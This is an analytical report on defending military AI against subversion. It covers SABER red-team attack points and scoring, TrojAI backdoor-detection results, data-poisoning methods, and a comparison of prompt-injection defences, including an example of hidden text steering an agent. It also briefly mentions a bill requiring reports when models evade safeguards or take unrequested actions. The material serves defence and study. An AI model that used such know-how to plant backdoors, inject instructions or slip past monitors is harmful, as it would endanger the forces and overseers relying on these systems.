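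Reviewing the code that an AI assistant writes is a good way to guard against a subverted model, because the reviewer doesn't need to know whether the model is sound. If a poisoned assistant inserts a weakness, the reviewer may spot it in the code, which is much easier to inspect than the model's weights. This becomes less likely as the assistant writes more code. A developer who used to review 200 lines a day and now receives 2,000 will either slow the project down or read less carefully.

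Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to write or test software. If the department later learns that one version of a model was poisoned, it can look up which programs contain that version's code instead of having to suspect everything written with AI during that period.

Other provisions protect secrets. Staff can't put non-public code or system designs into AI tools that the department hasn't approved or that run outside its own systems. For approved tools, officials want contracts that bar suppliers from sharing government data or training outside models on it.

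The rules Harper describes mainly cover the code an AI assistant produces and the data it is given. They would have been less useful against the Nx malware of 2025, which got developers' AI tools to search the developers' disks for sensitive files. Code review would not have caught this, because the tools didn't have to add any code to the project.

### A proposal to report AI incidents

If a military AI system is subverted today, the people who notice may tell only their own commander or supplier. In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed that the defence act for fiscal 2027 set up a programme to collect such cases. The summary in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes a system to report, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. It would cover development, testing and purchasing as well as operations.

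According to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, the proposal was the first of its kind. It included protected disclosures, which presumably means legal protection for people who report problems, but left other details vague. The definition of an incident is important. If staff must first establish that an enemy was responsible, they will report very little, since they often can't tell. A broader definition would bring in more false alarms, but would also let analysts see, for example, that ten units had the same odd failure in the same week.

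The benefit could be large even if staff still missed most attacks. Suppose, as before, that ten attacks succeed and that staff notice one in three. If they report every attack they notice, the chance that the central record contains none of them is:

(2/3)^10 ≈ 0.017

That is less than 2%, compared with 71% when the only evidence comes from the one in ten noticed attacks that become public. In practice some people would not report what they noticed, but the record would still be a much better source than the news on how often these attacks happen, though the public might not see it.

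The House committee approved the bill, including the programme, as MeriTalk reported. Section 1512 of the same draft would have set up a framework for getting new models onto the department's platforms quickly. The 2026 act's section on AI security is also numbered 1512.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December, based on the Senate committee's bill of 16 June and the bill the House passed on 22 July. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that both chambers released versions on 8 December and that differences remained. If the compromise includes the reporting programme, it is likely to be in Title XV, on cyberspace, where the House committee had put it. Committee approval doesn't guarantee that the compromise will include it, and none of this is binding until it becomes law.

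The December text of the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a smaller AI security measure in Section 234, a pilot programme for "automated data security posture management" for AI systems. Such software searches an organisation's storage for sensitive data and checks who can reach it. If an AI assistant had gradually gained access to most of a headquarters' files, the software could at least list the sensitive ones it can reach.

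### The Senate bill on frontier models

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a separate bill on companies that sell frontier models to the Pentagon. The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would give the department 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to disclose their security measures, who can access the models' weights, any break-ins or sabotage, and cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or took actions nobody had asked for (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

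The companies would also face three recurring deadlines:

| Duty | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Report a national security incident, such as stolen weights | 72 hours after discovery |
| Report a serious weakness or worrying behaviour in a model | 7 days after discovering that it is material |
| Confirm that earlier information is still complete and accurate | At least every 90 days |

The second deadline, seven days, starts only when a company discovers that a weakness is material, or important enough to matter. A company could see a weakness and spend months deciding whether it is material. The first deadline, 72 hours, is stricter, but at the pace of the Iran campaign, American forces would strike about 1,000 targets in that time.

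The $100 million threshold would spare small firms the burden, but attackers can also get in through them. A contractor paid $2 million to label pictures of trucks could poison a recognition model, yet its contract would fall far below the threshold. The four frontier contracts of 2025 were each worth "up to" $200 million, so whether they meet the threshold could depend on whether the department counts the ceiling or the money it has spent.

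Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place", while Banks stressed theft by adversaries and insider threats. The bill would address both concerns, because the department can't judge a supplier's model without knowing what has gone wrong with it. In October the bill was only a proposal. Its reporting rules would be mandatory, but its security guidance would be voluntary.

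### Britain, NATO and others

Outside the United States, the public texts are mostly shorter on technical detail, and several of the most useful ones are civilian.

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. Unlike the American guide, its first part is a directive that the ministry's staff must follow. It covers ethics, law and safety as well as security, and is mostly about who is responsible for an AI system and how they should show that it is dependable. For cybersecurity in general, the ministry has moved since 2023 to an approach called Secure by Design, which makes the people running a project responsible for its cyber risk throughout its life. The American system relies more on a separate authorising official. The British approach may make it harder for a project team to treat security as someone else's job,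 but it leaves decisions about that risk to people who want the project to succeed.

In NATO's 2021 AI strategy, the allies expected enemies to exploit flaws in their AI and agreed to try to protect it from interference, manipulation and sabotage. They also called for security certification and audits designed for AI. A revised strategy in 2024 placed more emphasis on shared testing. These are political commitments, and each ally still writes the rules for its own forces. NATO has a more direct interest in protecting AI now that it uses AI at its own headquarters, including a version of Maven that it bought in 2025.

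Australia's 2024 policy on responsible AI in government exempts the defence portfolio. The best-known public text on Australian military AI, *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2021), is a research report, not an order. But Australia's cybersecurity agency has joined American, British and other agencies in publishing advice on deploying AI securely, which Australian forces can choose to use.

Israel's armed forces use AI heavily but publish little about how they protect it. The country's civilian cyber agency joined others in backing the international *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* in November 2023. Their recommendations include modelling the threats to an organisation's AI, checking its suppliers and planning for incidents. The guidelines are voluntary and do not describe what Israeli intelligence units do before putting a model into service.

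China's clearest public statement on military AI is a position paper it submitted to UN weapons talks in December 2021. The paper urged countries to make AI safer, more reliable and more controllable, and to keep weapons under human control. Chinese diplomats wrote it to influence other governments, so it is poor evidence of how the People's Liberation Army checks its own models.

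## How do armed forces test their AI as an enemy would?

Random tests rarely include the inputs an enemy would choose, so an armed force needs a red team, a group that attacks its own side's system to find weaknesses. Almost all public information about red teams for military AI is American, and most of it concerns SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a two-year DARPA programme.

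### What DARPA said was missing

On 12 March 2025, SABER's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian of the US Army, presented the programme to potential contractors. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) described the security risks of battlefield AI as "unknown" and stated that "operational AI red-teaming does not exist". Operational testing means trying out a finished system in conditions close to real use.

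The Pentagon tests ordinary cybersecurity in six phases, ending with a red team that plays the enemy. For AI, Bastian could cite only early steps, such as thinking through security requirements and finding weaknesses in isolation. The Pentagon also had no suitable tools or site for testing AI, and no guidelines for certifying an AI red team.

His claim was slightly too strong. According to AFCEA's *Army Cyber Researchers Develop AI Red Teaming Capabilities*, his previous team at the Army Cyber Institute had already helped with AI red-teaming for TITAN, an Army system that gathers intelligence for targeting. But the Pentagon probably lacked a process that other teams could repeat in the field.

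Published attacks on AI don't show how large the risk is. In most of them, the researchers have the model's weights and control its input exactly, which an enemy in the field can't count on. DARPA's solicitation for the programme, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), therefore treats the published results as an upper bound. The camouflaged Peugeot fits this view, since it fooled detectors much less often outdoors than in simulation. But the bound covers only attacks that researchers have tried. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Bastian worried about enemies who combine several methods, an approach few researchers have studied.

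### Which attacks count

Bastian sorted attacks into a grid by the attacker's route and the attack's effect. In this grid, electronic warfare covers jamming and other uses of electromagnetic energy against sensors and radios.

| Route | Effect on ordinary software or electronics | Effect on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber or electronic warfare | Jam a drone's radio link. Excluded | Break into a server and alter a model's weights. Included |
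| AI | Use a language model to find a hole in a network. Excluded | Paint a truck with a pattern calculated to fool a detector. Included |

SABER covers any attack that works by affecting the AI, whatever the method. A red team may feed a vehicle false camera images so that its AI steers it off the road, but it may not take over the steering directly. This rule keeps the programme focused on AI. It also means that the results will show how vulnerable the AI is, not the whole vehicle, since a real enemy would also take over the steering if it could.

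By including ordinary hacking that ends in an effect on the AI, DARPA covers a practical route that academic work often ignores.

### Where the red team can interfere

Bastian told SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model". His slides trace the whole path from the scene in front of a sensor to the model's answer, and mark eight points where an enemy could interfere:

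| Point | Interference |
|---|---|
| Scene, while the owner collects data | Arrange it so that the training data mislead the model |
| Sensors | Manipulate them directly |
| Link from sensors to database | Corrupt the data on the way |
| Training database | Break in and poison the data |
| Model in development | Alter the model itself |
| Feed to the model in service | Degrade what the model receives |
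| Model in service | Query it to learn about its design or training data |
| Scene, while the model is in service | Add a backdoor trigger or a pattern that fools the model |

An attack may need several of these points. Someone who breaks into the database can train the model to ignore trucks with a yellow square, but the attack has no effect until someone else paints the squares. DARPA calls such a sequence an "AI kill chain". Few organisations have hackers, jamming specialists, machine-learning researchers and good printers, so DARPA is assembling its red team from several contractors and government laboratories.

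### The ground vehicle and the drone

SABER has two exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving vehicle as it crosses rough terrain. In the second, it tries to stop small helicopter-type drones from completing reconnaissance or strike missions. The blue teams, which own the vehicle and the drones, provide them for the tests and support the testing. Contractors build the attack tools, and a government team uses them.

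Each exercise lasts nine months and has four week-long experiments, in months one, three, six and nine. In the first experiment, the government team uses only existing methods to set a baseline. It adds the contractors' tools in the other three.

The red team gets no passwords, planted backdoors or weights in advance. DARPA officials promised in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) to compare four levels of access, from "white-box", where the attacker knows the model's internals, to "hidden-box", where the attacker knows almost nothing. This comparison could be one of the most useful results because it would show how much an enemy gains in the field by recovering the weights from a crashed drone. So far, researchers have measured this only in the laboratory. The officials also planned to test poisoned data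 and vary the attacks' stealth.

The ground vehicle has normal and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. One bidder assumed the vehicle would come from RACER, DARPA's off-road driving programme, and the officials didn't correct this. DARPA announced when the programme finished that RACER's software runs on any vehicle with suitable sensors, so a weakness in the software could affect many kinds of vehicle.

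The main measure for the ground vehicle is its average speed when driving itself. This is easy to measure and suits an attack that makes the vehicle see obstacles everywhere. It is less useful for subversion, because an attack that sent the vehicle at full speed into an ambush would still produce a high average speed.

SABER covers models that interpret sensor data, because DARPA expects armed forces to use these widely in the near term. It leaves out language models, which Bastian noted industry was already red-teaming. The results will therefore be of little use in assessing the assistants and agents on GenAI.mil. The red team will tell the blue teams what it found, but improving the tested systems is outside the programme.

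### What has happened since 2025

DARPA moved the deadline for proposals from 6 May to 3 June 2025, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Deadline extended on project to determine vulnerability of military AI systems* (2025). It had told bidders to expect a start in early November, but the known contracts came later:

- Lockheed Martin won about $4.7 million on 1 February 2026, as listed in BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*.
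- BAE Systems won $3.9 million the same month (Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026)).
- Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May to develop attacks in the physical world and take part in field tests.

These add up to about $12.6 million, and there may be other awards. DARPA had warned bidders of a "limited budget".

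The plan sets aside four months for preparation before the ground exercise. If the programme started in February 2026, the ground exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027, and three of its four experiments should take place by the end of that November. The drone exercise would follow from March to November 2027.

There seem to be no public results yet. There may never be many, because SABER is classified Secret and its contractors need DARPA's approval to publish anything. DARPA's *SABER*, the programme's web page, describes the operational risks as "largely unknown", which is slightly milder than Bastian's wording in March 2025.

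### How SABER keeps score

The red team's score, *R*, combines the damage an attack does with the time and money it takes:

*R* = 1/(θ_P·*P* + θ_T·*T* + θ_C·*C*)

- *P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance.
- *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing and delivering the attack, scaled to lie between zero and one.
- The three weights, written θ, show how much each part matters, and sum to one.

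A good attack leaves the system with little performance and is quick and cheap. All three numbers are then small, which makes *R* large.

Suppose the vehicle normally averages 20 km/h and manages 8 km/h under attack, so *P* is 0.4. The attack takes half the maximum time (*T* = 0.5) and 30% of the maximum cost (*C* = 0.3). Performance has a weight of 0.5, and time and cost have 0.25 each:

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.4

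*R* = 1/0.4 = 2.5

DARPA wants *R* to rise above the baseline by 10% in month three, 20% in month six and 40% in month nine. If the baseline were 2.5, the month-nine target would be 3.5. The red team could reach it by slowing the vehicle to about 3.4 km/h without changing the time or money spent, or by leaving the vehicle at 8 km/h and cutting both time and cost by 57%. A commander would want to know which had happened, but *R* alone doesn't show it.

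The score can also rate very different attacks equally. With these weights, an attack that takes no time, costs nothing and has no effect scores 2, the same as one that stops the vehicle completely but takes the maximum time and money. A heavier weight on performance would reduce the problem, and DARPA says it wants the score to show such trade-offs, not to find one best attack. The weights may differ between the two exercises, in which case a vehicle's score would not be comparable with a drone's.

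### Two oddities in the slides

Bastian's slides describe 1/*R* as "a proxy measure for operational security risk". In the example, 1/*R* is 0.4. If the red team improves its score to 3.5 by making its attacks faster, cheaper or more damaging, this supposed measure of risk drops to 0.29.

*R* itself would at least rise with risk. 1/*R* is closer to a measure of security, because it is high when the system keeps working and attacks are slow and expensive. The solicitation, published the same day, defines the score without calling its inverse a measure of risk, so the line on the slide may be a mistake. Neither number fully measures risk, because neither includes how likely an enemy is to try the attack or the consequences of a failed mission.

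The other oddity concerns the drones. One chart in the slides uses the mission success rate for normal performance and the mission *failure* rate for performance under attack. Suppose a drone normally completes 80% of its missions. A moderate attack cuts this to 30% and a strong one to 10%. With the same weights, time and cost as before, the scores are:

| Attack | *P* from the slides' chart | *R* | *P* from success rates only | *R* |
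|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (30% succeed, 70% fail) | 0.70/0.80 = 0.875 | 1.6 | 0.30/0.80 = 0.375 | 2.6 |
| Strong (10% succeed, 90% fail) | 0.90/0.80 = 1.125 | 1.3 | 0.10/0.80 = 0.125 | 3.8 |

If the chart is read literally, the stronger attack gets the lower score. Its *P* is also above one, although DARPA specifies a ratio between zero and one. According to the solicitation, the aim of the drone exercise is to reduce the success rate, so the testers presumably divide one success rate by another.

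### PROTECT and the shortage of testers

The Army Cyber Institute has also been building a testing platform, PROTECT (Platform for Robustness and Operational Testing to Enhance Cybersecurity Technology), for an Army research centre. After a user loads a model and its data, PROTECT runs simulated attacks on them and reports the weaknesses. The public description, from an interview Bastian gave AFCEA before he moved to DARPA, includes no results.

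A platform like this could screen many models cheaply before any vehicle tests in the desert. But simulated attacks on a model leave out much of the path that SABER covers.

Few people can do the field tests. The Army's Threat Systems Management Office, which normally plays the enemy in tests, had never done so "from a counter-AI perspective", Bastian said. He thought it could take another couple of years to develop the necessary tools and training. The office is among the organisations that DARPA expects to take over SABER's methods.

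*AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI, describes the same shortage. Cyber red teams know how to break into infrastructure but usually lack expertise in attacking models, while machine-learning specialists may lack the skills of state hackers. The paper recommends that the government pay for regular red-team exercises against AI companies, and names the defence department as one possible organiser. It also says it is unclear how to red-team the poisoning of pretraining data. This is probably difficult because a realistic test would require training a large model on poisoned data, which is very expensive.

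AI could do part of this testing. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation*, Shaikh, Bastian and Shah (2026) built an automatic red team to attack a network defended by AI agents. A language model plans the attack, and a second program, trained by trial and error, chooses the individual steps. The combination was effective, whereas language models alone couldn't keep up an attack through several stages. The tests used only a simulated company network, and stronger language models may do better. Bastian has a similar aim for SABER, an agent that studies a system and recommends which attacks to try.

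### Testing the Army's new command system

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the Army's new battlefield software. Its single interface gives access to more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers, including tools for planning, drone operations and tracking units. Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with partners including Palantir and Microsoft.

On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, a technology chief in the US Army's information office, signed an internal memo warning that an early version of Anduril and Palantir's battlefield communication system had serious security flaws. Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk,' US Army memo* (2025) reported that the Army should treat the system as a "very high risk" and quoted the memo as saying "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". The Army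 also could not verify that the software was secure.

The Army replied that it had dealt with several of the risks, according to Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Collins (2025), in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*, attributes the same assurance to the Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, so both accounts rely on the Army's own statements.

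These were ordinary security flaws, but they would also have made subversion easier. Anyone who can't see what users are doing can't tell whether an officer or a hijacked assistant opened a file.

The Army then tested NGC2 almost every month with the 4th Infantry Division. After an event in January and February 2026, Army evaluators reported progress on NGC2's AI applications but left a review of the system's vulnerabilities for later events (GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026)). But Army Cyber Command assessed the system's cyber defences alongside the tests for about a year and passed its findings to the developers, its commander told reporters.

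The largest test took place in July 2026 at Fort Irwin, a 1,000-square-mile training area in the Mojave Desert. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* describes soldiers with tablets fighting a mock battle while security teams scanned new software as it arrived. Some soldiers lost access to parts of the system when connections failed, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup. Officials said afterwards in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* that NGC2 was "ready to scale".

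During recent testing, monitoring software detected one application behaving oddly and automatically cut it off while investigators checked whether an enemy had compromised it. Axios doesn't report what they found. The automatic response is a good sign because it contains a problem before anyone knows the cause. But it works only if the application behaves oddly as software, and a planning tool may give bad advice while running normally. An enemy might also trigger the monitor to cut off an application that soldiers need.

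Public accounts of the NGC2 tests describe code scans, risk assessments and cyber assessments. None describes an attack on the AI itself, such as planting false reports for a model to summarise. The Army may have tried this without saying so. If it hasn't, NGC2 has passed a demanding test of its radios and software, but the Army hasn't tested whether an enemy can manipulate its AI. The Army wants $4 billion for the system in fiscal 2027, more than 300 times the value of the three known SABER contracts, so a few realistic attacks on its models would add little to the cost.

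### Whose AI attacks in the tabletop exercises?

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through a crisis without using real equipment. Bastian told AFCEA that cyber tabletops for a command system that includes AI "don't really exist". The Army has since held two senior-level AI tabletops, but neither seems to have filled that gap.

The first, in September 2025, brought together about 15 chief executives. It led to a project to supply AI models to front-line units, automate budgeting and manage supply chains, so it was mostly about adopting AI.

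On 27 April 2026, 14 cybersecurity executives spent half a day at the Pentagon for a U.S. Army tabletop exercise. According to the Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), the scenario was a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific in which an enemy used AI to attack Army networks faster than people could respond. The participants had to find existing AI tools that would help the defenders, so the Army's own AI served as a defense against the enemy's.

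That is reasonable to rehearse, and companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which sent executives, are well placed to help. But they also sell AI, which makes them less likely to dwell on how an enemy might subvert it. The exercise also looked at gaps in policy, and the head of Army Cyber Command left with 19 points to work on. Some may concern the security of the Army's own models, but the Army hasn't published the list.

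An exercise on subversion could begin on the eve of an attack, when the truck-finding model's daily count drops from 40 trucks to five without explanation. The players would have to decide who may switch the model off, who tells the other units that use it, and what they will rely on instead.

The Army chose three projects to follow up the April exercise, all using AI for cyber defense, according to Breaking Defense's August article *Army cyber defenses need 'dedicated funding' for AI, top official says*. Project Griffin would detect threats on Army networks and act against them. A second project would deploy AI agents to deceive intruders, and a third would use agents to audit the security of suppliers and of the Army's own network. The audits might catch a careless supplier before it delivers a tampered model. But Griffin would itself be worth attacking, because it would read data that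 an intruder can partly write and would have the authority to act on it.

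## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

The most dependable defences against subversion are fairly ordinary engineering measures, such as checking that nobody has altered a file or giving an agent fewer permissions. Defences designed to recognise a poisoned model or a hostile document often do well in tests but worse against an attacker who adapts. Nearly all of these defences reduce accuracy, cost money or slow the system down, and none works against every attack.

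### Provenance records and signatures

A provenance record for the truck-finding model would show who collected each batch of training pictures, who labelled it, and which versions of the model learned from it. If the army later finds that a labelling contractor was dishonest, it can trace every affected model. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, adds that such records deter insiders. The main drawback is that a large training pipeline generates a huge number of records and needs special systems to handle them. The records also can't show that the data are good, so a batch poisoned by a contractor nobody suspects would still have records that look normal.

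A digital signature protects the finished weights. The developer uses a secret key to compute a short code from the file, and the army checks the code before loading the model. The check fails if anyone has changed even one weight since the file was signed, but it can't detect poisoning that happened before then. Signing a model file costs very little and gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas most other defences give only probabilities. Signing training data as sensors collect it is harder, because the methods work poorly with large volumes of data and real-time systems.

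### Cleaning the data and toughening the model

Data filters remove training examples that look out of place, such as a truck labelled "no vehicle" among hundreds of similar trucks labelled "truck". They are fast and cheap to run, and work against crude attacks. Draganov and colleagues found that they don't work well against poisoned data designed to look normal. A strict filter also deletes rare but genuine examples, which might be an army's only pictures of a new enemy launcher.

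Another approach is adversarial training, in which engineers create misleading examples and train the model to handle them correctly. To counter painted trucks, they would add pictures of trucks painted in many attack patterns, all labelled "truck". Hershkovitz reports that the method also helps against several kinds of data poisoning. He says, without giving figures, that it needs more computing power, lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and works poorly against new kinds of attack. An enemy who invents a new pattern may therefore force the army to repeat the training.

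An army can also train several models on different parts of the data and use the majority's answer. If a contractor poisoned one part, the models trained on the other parts can outvote the bad one. Running five models takes about five times the computing power of running one, which is practical in a data centre but difficult on a small drone. Voting fails if the same poison works on most of the models.

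Some training methods come with a mathematical guarantee that a small share of bad data can't change the model's behaviour much. Hershkovitz notes that these methods are resource-intensive, hard to apply to large modern networks, and usually protect only against simple attacks such as changed labels.

### What TrojAI found

In 2019 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced TrojAI, a programme to detect backdoors in finished models. It focused on finished models because many organisations buy or download models without seeing the training data. Teams submitted detectors, which the evaluators ran on models the teams hadn't seen. The programme's final report is *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

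The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is quick and works best on small models, when the tester has similar clean and poisoned models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input that reliably makes the model give one particular answer. If the search finds a small yellow square that makes the model miss any truck, the model probably has a backdoor. Trigger inversion takes far more computing power than weight analysis, and it relies on the trigger being small and consistent.

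The table shows the best scores for trigger inversion. A score of 1 means the detector always ranked a poisoned model as more suspicious than a clean one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Kind of model | Best score in each round |
|---|---|
| Image classifiers, 2020–2022 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Small text models, 2021–2022 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Object detectors, 2022–2023 | 0.93 to 0.96 |
| Network-traffic classifiers, 2024 | 0.71 |
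| Large language models, 2024 | 1.00 |

BAIT, one of the detectors behind the perfect score for language models, relies on the fact that many backdoors make a model produce a fixed sentence. Once the model has produced the first word, each following word becomes unusually likely. BAIT therefore tries every word in the model's vocabulary as a starting point and checks whether a suspiciously fixed sentence follows. In a wider test on 125 models, it scored 0.98 on average, against 0.61 for older methods. But a backdoor that made a model slightly underestimate enemy fuel stocks would not produce a fixed sentence for BAIT to find.

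The backdoors in the contest models were also very reliable, working more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later took the four detectors that had scored perfectly and tested them on a set that included 12 models with less reliable backdoors. Results varied a lot, and the worst score was about the level of guessing. The problem isn't universal, since less reliable backdoors had lowered the typical score by less than 0.05 in an earlier round with smaller text models. An enemy could still make good use of a backdoor that works half the time if it can paint the trigger on 200 trucks.

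False alarms were a persistent problem. Clean models sometimes learn shortcuts of their own, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector can mistake these "natural trojans" for backdoors. Suppose an army screens 1,000 models, of which ten are poisoned, with a detector that catches 90% of the poisoned models and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones:

- Poisoned models flagged: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- Clean models flagged: 990 × 0.1 = 99

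Only 9 of the 108 alarms, or about 8%, are right. The army would have to either investigate all 108 models or throw them all away, including 99 good ones. Even a false alarm may be worth some attention, since an enemy can exploit a natural shortcut too.

Removing a backdoor is harder than finding one. Engineers can prune the suspicious parts of the network or retrain the model on clean examples, but Reese and colleagues say nobody can be certain that the backdoor is gone. Hershkovitz considers full retraining on verified data the most reliable remedy, but this is extremely expensive for a large language model. Rejecting the suspect model is probably cheaper if another supplier has a suitable one.

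TrojAI did little or no work on agents or on models with more than seven billion parameters. Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis". The results support scanning models before use, especially small recognition models, but a scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that a large language model has no backdoor.

### How well do injection defences hold up?

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences against prompt injection in AI agents. It tested each defence with a fixed set of attacks and then with a program that adapted its attacks using only whether each attempt had worked. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on agents using GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model.

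| Defence | Type | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters incoming text | 0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filters incoming text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filters incoming text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits what the agent may do | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard would look perfect to a buyer who saw only the results for fixed attacks. A low attack success rate can also come from the model rather than the defence. With no defence, the fixed attacks worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time.

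The filters PIGuard and ProtectAI also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless text the agents needed. DRIFT reduced it by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini and by 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5. Progent, which restricts the tools an agent can use for each task, reduced it by at most seven points and let through 7.7% of adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) says that Progent's developers reported 0.5% to 4.2% on a larger model. Some of the researchers behind *AutoDojo* also developed ROPE, one of the defences that did well, so they had an interest in the outcome.

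Vague requests were the most dangerous. When users left the choice of action entirely to a document, as in "do everything on my to-do list", the fixed attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time against an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent. The rates for more specific requests were 43.3% and 63.9%. An officer therefore takes less risk by asking for a summary of one letter than by telling the assistant to deal with the morning's mail.

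### Keeping outside text away from the plan

The most effective defence in Ma and colleagues' comparison was CaMeL, which splits the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the design. With the haulage company's hostile offer, it would work roughly like this:

1. A planning model sees the officer's request for a summary, but not the offer. It writes a short program that opens the file, has it summarised and shows the result.
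2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the offer and writes the summary.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it, and blocks any step that would break those rules.

The hidden sentences contain a request for fuel delivery dates, but the program has no file search, and the second model can't add one. The sentences can still corrupt the summary, because the model that reads them also writes it. CaMeL therefore protects the army's files much better than it protects the officer from false information.

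Researchers disagree about how much usefulness is lost. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning. Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced the number of completed tasks more than any other defence on four of the five models they tested.

*INFUSE* (2026) reports a more discouraging result for agents that type commands on a computer. Its researchers adapted Progent and the main idea of CaMeL to such agents, and neither clearly reduced the number of successful attacks. They didn't test the full CaMeL system and don't extend their conclusion to it. Progent also cut task completion by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with usable figures. Of the added defences, only training the model itself to resist injection measurably helped. Permissions are probably easier to write for a banking assistant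 with a dozen tools than for an agent with a command line, which can do almost anything.

Checking a model's output can work better than asking the model to protect itself. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks from an adaptive program. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked its secrets. Nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks when ordinary code checked each answer before the user received it. However, such a check is easier to write for a few known secrets than for everything a headquarters wants to protect.

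### Approvals and logs

An agent can also ask a person for approval before it does anything with serious consequences. In the haulage example, a request to open an unfamiliar web address might have alerted the officer. Approval doesn't help with a false summary, because that requires no unusual action. Approving requests also takes time. If 1,000 people each approve ten actions a day and spend 15 seconds on each, the headquarters loses about 42 working hours a day. People who see that many requests may also stop reading them. It makes more sense to require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending a file outside or deleting one.

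Investigators need logs to find out what an agent read and did, though logs don't stop an attack. The main burdens are storage and security, since a log of full prompts contains copies of sensitive documents and becomes a target itself.

The Army has asked for several of these safeguards in Project Griffin, its planned group of agents for defending networks. SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026) lists an automatic audit trail, a master kill switch and an undo function. In *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026), an Army official said that "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed". An undo function can reverse a bad firewall setting, but it can't bring back a file that an agent has sent to the enemy.

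### When do two detectors beat one?

Armed forces can also check one system against another. Suppose a drone has one detector for its ordinary camera and another for its thermal camera, and each misses 10% of camouflaged trucks. The drone reports a truck if either detector sees it, so a truck escapes only if both miss it:

chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses a truck the first has missed

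If the two detectors fail independently, the chance that both miss a truck is 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%. But if the same camouflage tends to fool both, the second detector will miss more than 10% of the trucks that the first missed.

| Second detector's miss rate on trucks the first has missed | Both miss | Trucks missed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1% | 10 |
| 50% | 5% | 50 |
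| 100% (same failures) | 10% | 100 |

Each detector still misses 10% of trucks overall in every row, so an army that tested them separately couldn't tell whether the pair would miss 10 trucks or 100.

Using two detectors also increases false alarms. If each detector reports a truck in 5% of empty scenes, and these errors are independent, at least one of them will do so in almost 10%.

An enemy will try to make the systems fail at the same time, as the designers of the Chinese foam board did with visible and infrared cameras. Patterns made for one detector also often work on another, so two models from different companies may be much less independent than they seem, especially if they were trained on the same public data. For example, two chat assistants could both repeat the same false load limit for a bridge.

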